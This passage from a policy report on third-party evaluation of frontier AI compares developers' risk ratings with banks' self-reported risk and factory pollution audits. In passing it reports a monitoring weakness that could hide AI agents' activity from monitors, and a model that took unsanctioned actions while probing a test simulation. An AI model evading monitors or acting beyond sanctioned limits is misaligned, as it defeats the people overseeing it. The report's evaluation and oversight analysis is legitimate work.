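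The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, looked for evidence that outside evaluators' findings change what companies do. Its paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
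| Adverse test results for an identifiable model or developer that could be a hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

A company's response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response. Governments did not do much better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

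The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing. The study counts a company as not responding if it fixed a flaw quietly or without naming the people who found it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share with no response would fall to 43%. The study also covers only published findings, so it misses flaws that an evaluator reported in private and the company fixed before anyone wrote about them. But outsiders can't verify a quiet fix, so a regulator can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or ignored it.

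The study recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Even a simple duty to answer each serious finding in writing would help to separate quiet fixes from neglect. (Stephen Casper, the study's first author, also co-wrote both of the papers on access by Charnock and colleagues, so these are not three independent voices for reform.)

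### Who chooses, pays and empowers the evaluator

Several arrangements for outside evaluation are now in use or under discussion, and most leave the developer a good deal of control.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institutes such as UK AISI | The government | Taxpayers | The institute can't insist |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | Varies | The evaluator can't insist |
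| White House accord | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | It breaks a voluntary pledge |
| Illinois's annual audits (SB 315) | The developer | The developer | It breaks state law |
| California's verifiers and auditor register (SB 813 and AB 1405) | The developer, if it wants one | Apparently the developer | Nothing, since use is voluntary |
| Industry standards body (proposed) | The body does the testing | Developers jointly | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
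| UK regulator (proposed) | Not settled | Not settled | The regulator could block the release |

Public institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for money. In 2024 a committee of British MPs reported that UK AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that developers still deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. That gives UK AISI a reason not to annoy developers, although it did publish the Astra results.

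Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could hide much of the agents' activity from the monitors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

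These visits examined monitoring and an incident but did not recheck a model's tier. METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic in the autumn came closer to doing so, because it measured the acceleration that one of Anthropic's thresholds describes. An evaluator inside the company is well placed to check a rating because it can compare the official justification with internal test results and ask staff about their doubts.

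In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release mentioned this potential conflict of interest.

On 29 September, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI). They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord extends the idea of outside evaluation to Meta and xAI, which had never answered the OECD's questionnaire. But because the pledge is voluntary, a company can still choose a lenient auditor or limit what the auditor examines.

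Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. Such an audit can miss a bad rating, because a developer may follow its own procedure and still put a model in too low a tier. It should work better for disputes over what a framework's wording requires, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the audit covers whether the developer follows its framework, an independent auditor would have to decide what the wording means.

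California's SB 813 and AB 1405 provide for independent verification organisations and registered auditors, but developers don't have to use them. Anthropic's draft federal bill also provides for registered evaluators. Registration may keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer can still pick the most accommodating one on the list. Evidence from factory audits suggests that who pays an auditor affects the result.

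Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July that developers jointly fund a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under US government oversight. According to TechCentral, most of its board would be independent, and developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The rules would cover open models, which the federal government's current framework leaves out. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September.

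Hassabis expects developers to volunteer for testing because being tested would show that they matter, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Prestige could attract a developer that wants to look capable, just as it can encourage developers to over-rate their models' risk. But it gives that developer no reason to be candid during testing, because the prestige comes from taking part. It also does little to attract a company that would rather hide a dangerous model.

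Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. He warns that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

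In its November report *Guardrails for Growth*, the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade called for stronger powers in Britain. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence showed that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of independent verification.

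One proposal is for ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, UK AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification of a safety claim, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access and have a system reassessed when its capabilities or safeguards changed materially. Developers could then no longer choose whether to be checked, but so far this is only a recommendation.

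### Leaks, cost, short deadlines and capture

Developers' most common worry is that evaluators will leak secrets. An evaluator with access to output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and one who tests several companies' models could carry know-how from one company to another. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) recognise a tension between giving evaluators enough access and protecting proprietary systems.

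Several safeguards can reduce the risk. Evaluators can work on site with company devices, or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Bank supervision already uses similar safeguards. The European Central Bank's inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems, and certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

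Testing a model without safeguards is also dangerous. UK AISI had a lapse when it ran seven models on two simulated networks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers disabled and access to the live internet, took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulation. UK AISI had not told the models exactly how they were allowed to use the internet, and has since tightened its security. The episode is a good reason to impose containment rules on evaluators, but it does little to support leaving testing to developers, since OpenAI's own containment failed far more seriously in July.

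Outside evaluation takes up staff time for both the developer and the evaluator. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the developer would help, and preventing one incident might save enough money to pay for many evaluations. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, says only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work. UK AISI saves effort by starting with automated tests that take a week or two, including checks and reporting, and moving to longer ones only if the results are worrying or surprising. However, a quick test may miss an ability, and the evaluation would then stop too early.

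Short deadlines are also due to cost. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If each day of delay costs a developer $1.1 million, as in the earlier example, waiting four weeks for an evaluation would cost about $31 million, so few developers would do it voluntarily. The developer may also change the model during those weeks, so that the evaluator has tested a different version from the one that goes on sale.

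Embedded evaluators could avoid much of the delay by working continuously and testing versions of the model during training. Deeper access can also make up for some lost time, because testers who can see output probabilities need fewer samples to get precise results. Neither fully substitutes for enough testing time, since a tester with four days can't design a new test for an unexpected ability, however much of the model they can see.

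Capture is harder to fix, because most evaluators need the developers' goodwill. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, apart from free use of their products. It admits that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, replies that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed those of the people they assess.

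METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, and several evaluators now follow a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they disclose conflicts and test conditions. SecureBio's short deadline is public because of such a disclosure. But disclosure doesn't give an evaluator the power to demand more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power", and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

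Some critics reject the whole approach. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that it reverses the burden of proof, because a company may carry on until someone else shows that its model is dangerous. This criticism is fair for any system that lets a developer release a model because an evaluator found no danger. It is weaker under a rule-out standard, where the evaluator only has to find flaws in the developer's case. The Commons committee's proposal would move Britain towards such a standard by making developers of high-risk systems substantiate their safety claims.

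## Evidence from banks and factory auditors

Large banks estimate their own risks for regulators, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hire auditors to report their pollution to the state. Researchers have checked both kinds of report against later outcomes or a second measurement, which is rarely possible with AI. If a developer rates a model as unable to help build a biological weapon and no attack follows, the rating may have been right, or nobody may have tried to build one with the model's help.

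### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Without regulation, banks tend to hold too little capital, because deposit insurance and bailouts shift part of the cost of a failure to other people.

The Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, at first sorted loans into a few broad classes with fixed capital requirements. A bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured loans to a company, however risky the company was, so it could earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital. Basel II, a revision Germany introduced in 2007, lets a bank use its own models instead. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. For a probability of 0.38%, the requirement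 is about €5.20 per €100 lent.

The bank's estimate corresponds to a developer's rating, and the capital it must hold corresponds to the safeguards that come with a tier. German supervisors had more control over the estimates than California or the European Union has over AI ratings. They had to approve each model before it counted toward capital requirements. The bank had to have used the model for at least three years and had to check it against actual defaults every year.

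### German loans and their defaults

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted the new rules. These banks moved their loans to the new rules in groups over several years, as supervisors approved the models. In the meantime, they reported default probabilities for all the loans, but only the estimates for loans already moved affected their capital requirements. The researchers could therefore compare estimates that saved a bank money with estimates that didn't.

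The data come from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. For loans where the banks' estimates affected how much capital they had to hold, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted. For loans where the estimates had no effect, banks reported 2.6% and 2.2% defaulted. When different banks lent to the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that didn't. This gap lasted through the recovery, so the 2009 recession can't explain it.

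The table divides the loans that affected capital into four equal groups by reported default probability.

| Reported probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100, using reported probabilities | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
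| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks under-reported most on the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

Banks may have known that these loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged an average of 8.8% interest on them, compared with 7.9% on the others. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, which Behn and colleagues inferred from repayments for a small share of the loans. The researchers do not allege fraud. They consider a more innocent explanation, in which the bank whose model is too optimistic about a company offers the best terms and wins its business. Something similar could happen in AI if the developer with the most reassuring tests is the first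 to release. The banks held too little capital in either case, so a regulator has reason to correct a biased rating even if it can't prove intent.

The bias was also hard to spot. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules took effect, which supervisors would have noticed. Instead, the shortfall was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before, by about one percentage point as measured in 2010. The approved models were even slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A developer's tests could likewise rank its models in the right order while placing all of them too low on the risk scale.

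### Several banks, one borrower

Several banks often share a very large loan, and each estimates the same borrower's probability of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan. They used confidential US supervisory data on 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013.

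Banks with less capital, which gain most from a lower requirement, reported lower risk. Their estimates differed from those of well-capitalized banks by as much as one percentage point, while the median estimate was only 0.7%. For a typical loan, that gap could change the required capital by about a third. These figures come from a working paper. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), also finds that banks with less capital report lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans.

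The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as low-capital banks being less cautious by nature. The estimates from low-capital banks also explained less of the variation in interest rates on loans, which suggests that those estimates contained less information.

Banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than self-interest. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces the differences partly to the banks' models and to private information about the borrower. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks found large differences in estimated default probabilities, but only a few banks deviated consistently in one direction. A regulator should check for a consistent deviation across many of a company's ratings before suspecting it of bias. Even the median estimate can be too low, because every bank can hold less capital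 if it reports less risk.

### Trading losses and an automatic penalty

Banks also report the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. The bank's capital requirement is this figure times a multiplier, which rises with how often losses exceeded the figure in the past year. Unlike the rules for loans, this rule has a built-in penalty for under-reporting.

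The penalty may still be too small to deter a bank from underreporting. Suppose a bank's honest figure is €100 million and the multiplier is 3, so it needs €300 million of capital. If it reports €80 million, it needs only €240 million at first. Even if the extra violations later raise the multiplier to 3.5, it needs €280 million, which is still less than the €300 million it would have needed if it had reported honestly.

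*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that in the quarter after a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported figure substantially more often. The first draft, *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2014), reported that this happened three times as often after equity fell by one standard deviation, a fairly typical change.

A market crash that no honestly built model predicted can cause both falling equity and trading losses. To separate this from deliberate under-reporting, the researchers used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. Their results there support the view that banks were trying to save capital. They also found under-reporting most often when the whole financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) points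 out that the figures were therefore least informative when regulators most needed them. If AI developers behave similarly, their ratings will be least reliable when they are short of money or competing closely with rivals.

A bank can lower its risk figure without breaking a rule, because it may choose the simulation method, the holding period and how much past data to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. An AI developer has similar freedom when it chooses its tests and how much effort to put into them.

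### A floor under the banks' results

International regulators agreed in 2017 to limit how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Behn and colleagues describe three changes: a higher minimum for default probabilities, more detailed rules for estimating them, and an output floor, which stops a bank's model-based requirement from falling too far below the requirement under the standard approach.

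Suppose the standard approach would require €8 billion for each of three banks, and the floor is 70% of that, or €5.6 billion. (These figures are made up.)

| | Capital that the true risk calls for | Result of the bank's model | Capital required with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, honest bank | €4 billion | €4 billion | €5.6 billion |
| Bank that under-reports heavily | €7 billion | €4 billion | €5.6 billion |
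| Bank that under-reports a little | €7 billion | €6 billion | €6 billion |

The floor recovers about half of the missing capital at the second bank and none at the third. It also makes the safe bank hold €1.6 billion more capital than its risk justifies. That bank could now make much riskier loans without needing more capital, which is the problem Basel II was meant to solve. A higher floor would offset more under-reporting but would make this problem worse.

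Behn and colleagues say their findings support simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. Supervisors have also increased their checks. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations.

Major countries had not yet applied the floor when the researchers wrote, and banks were lobbying against it. US agencies proposed another package of changes to capital rules in March 2026, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog.

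### Auditors in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control pollution. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who files a false report can lose its licence, and no audit firm may work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

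Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Of 473 plants, they randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
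- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeated readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

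The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator penalized plants. When it acted against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, it threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for plants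 above ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed what plants did mainly where serious penalties were likely.

The researchers can't tell how much each part of the package contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over time if auditors began to collude with the people checking them. The reform made auditors more honest but did not get more plants to take part, as roughly 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in a typical year.

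### Borrowing these checks for AI

Independent payment is probably the easiest of these ideas to copy. Developers, who usually choose their own outside evaluators at present, could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the evaluator and pay it a fixed fee whatever the result. The fee would have to cover enough time for serious testing, or evaluators would cut corners as Gujarat's auditors did. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a few dozen qualified organisations, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn about a client.

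A regulator could also repeat a random sample of a developer's tests. If a developer reports 50 test results, five of them false, and the regulator repeats ten of the tests, it has about a 69% chance of finding at least one false result. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model it tested, along with the prompts, tools and scoring rules. Repeating a weak test would only produce the same low score, so the regulator would also need time to try harder to bring out the model's abilities in the tests it sampled.

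Paying inspectors for accuracy requires knowing the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever pays the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a hidden ability trained into a copy of a model, then see which evaluators find it. An evaluator that found it might still miss an ability that arose by itself, but one that repeatedly failed to find planted abilities would be a poor choice for checking ratings.

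Having several evaluators rate the same model would show how much the result depends on who does the testing. UK AISI and OpenAI, for example, ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders for straying beyond their assigned targets. The evaluators should submit their ratings before seeing anyone else's. Plosser and Santos warn that when regulators compare banks' estimates, a bank may report what it thinks the others will report. Some evidence suggests that an independent opinion also restrains the company. In Behn and colleagues' data, banks under-reported less for borrowers with a public credit rating, although very few borrowers had one.

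An AI regulator could adapt the multiplier for trading risk to use evidence that arrives after a release. It could count how often outsiders get a model to do something its developer had rated it unable to do. After several such cases, the developer would have to add a larger safety margin to its next ratings. Some of the wrong ratings would be honest mistakes, but a developer that makes many of those also needs a larger margin.

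Regulators could set a floor for AI by giving each model a minimum tier based on its training compute, which good test results could not lower. Developers would gain less from weak testing, but some harmless models would have safeguards they don't need. However, the floor for banks is a percentage of an existing standard requirement, and AI has no accepted formula for danger, only loose proxies such as compute.

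### Rare disasters and immature tests

Banks are much easier to check because they make many loans, some of which default every year. If a bank reports a default probability of 1% on 10,000 loans, about 100 should default. If 150 do, bad luck probably isn't the explanation, unless a recession has hit many borrowers at once.

Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for this method. Suppose developers claim that each new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is one in 100. The chance of seeing no catastrophe after 20 models would be 82%, compared with 98% if the claim were true. A regulator could therefore learn very little from a clean record, and waiting for better statistics would mean risking a catastrophe.

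The safest German loans come closest to this situation. Banks reported a default probability of about 0.06% for them, but the actual rate was about 0.53%. Even at the higher rate, a supervisor who looked at 200 such loans for a year would see no defaults about a third of the time. Behn and colleagues could detect the gap because they combined data from many banks and several years. Under-reporting was worst where defaults were rarest, which is a bad sign for AI, although the steep capital formula also contributed to the under-reporting.

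Regulators can get more data from smaller events, such as successful jailbreaks and minor cyberattacks. This data helps show whether a company underestimates what its models can do, but a good record on small harms doesn't prove that its estimate of the largest ones is right.

The comparison with factories has a different weakness. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges that checked them used the same technology and standard procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. If their readings differed greatly at plant after plant, somebody was probably misreporting. But two honest teams testing the same AI model can get very different results because one writes better prompts or has more time. If a regulator fined evaluators for every ability that a later team found, it would mostly punish the less skilled ones. It would be fairer to punish an evaluator whose reported results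 don't match its own logs.
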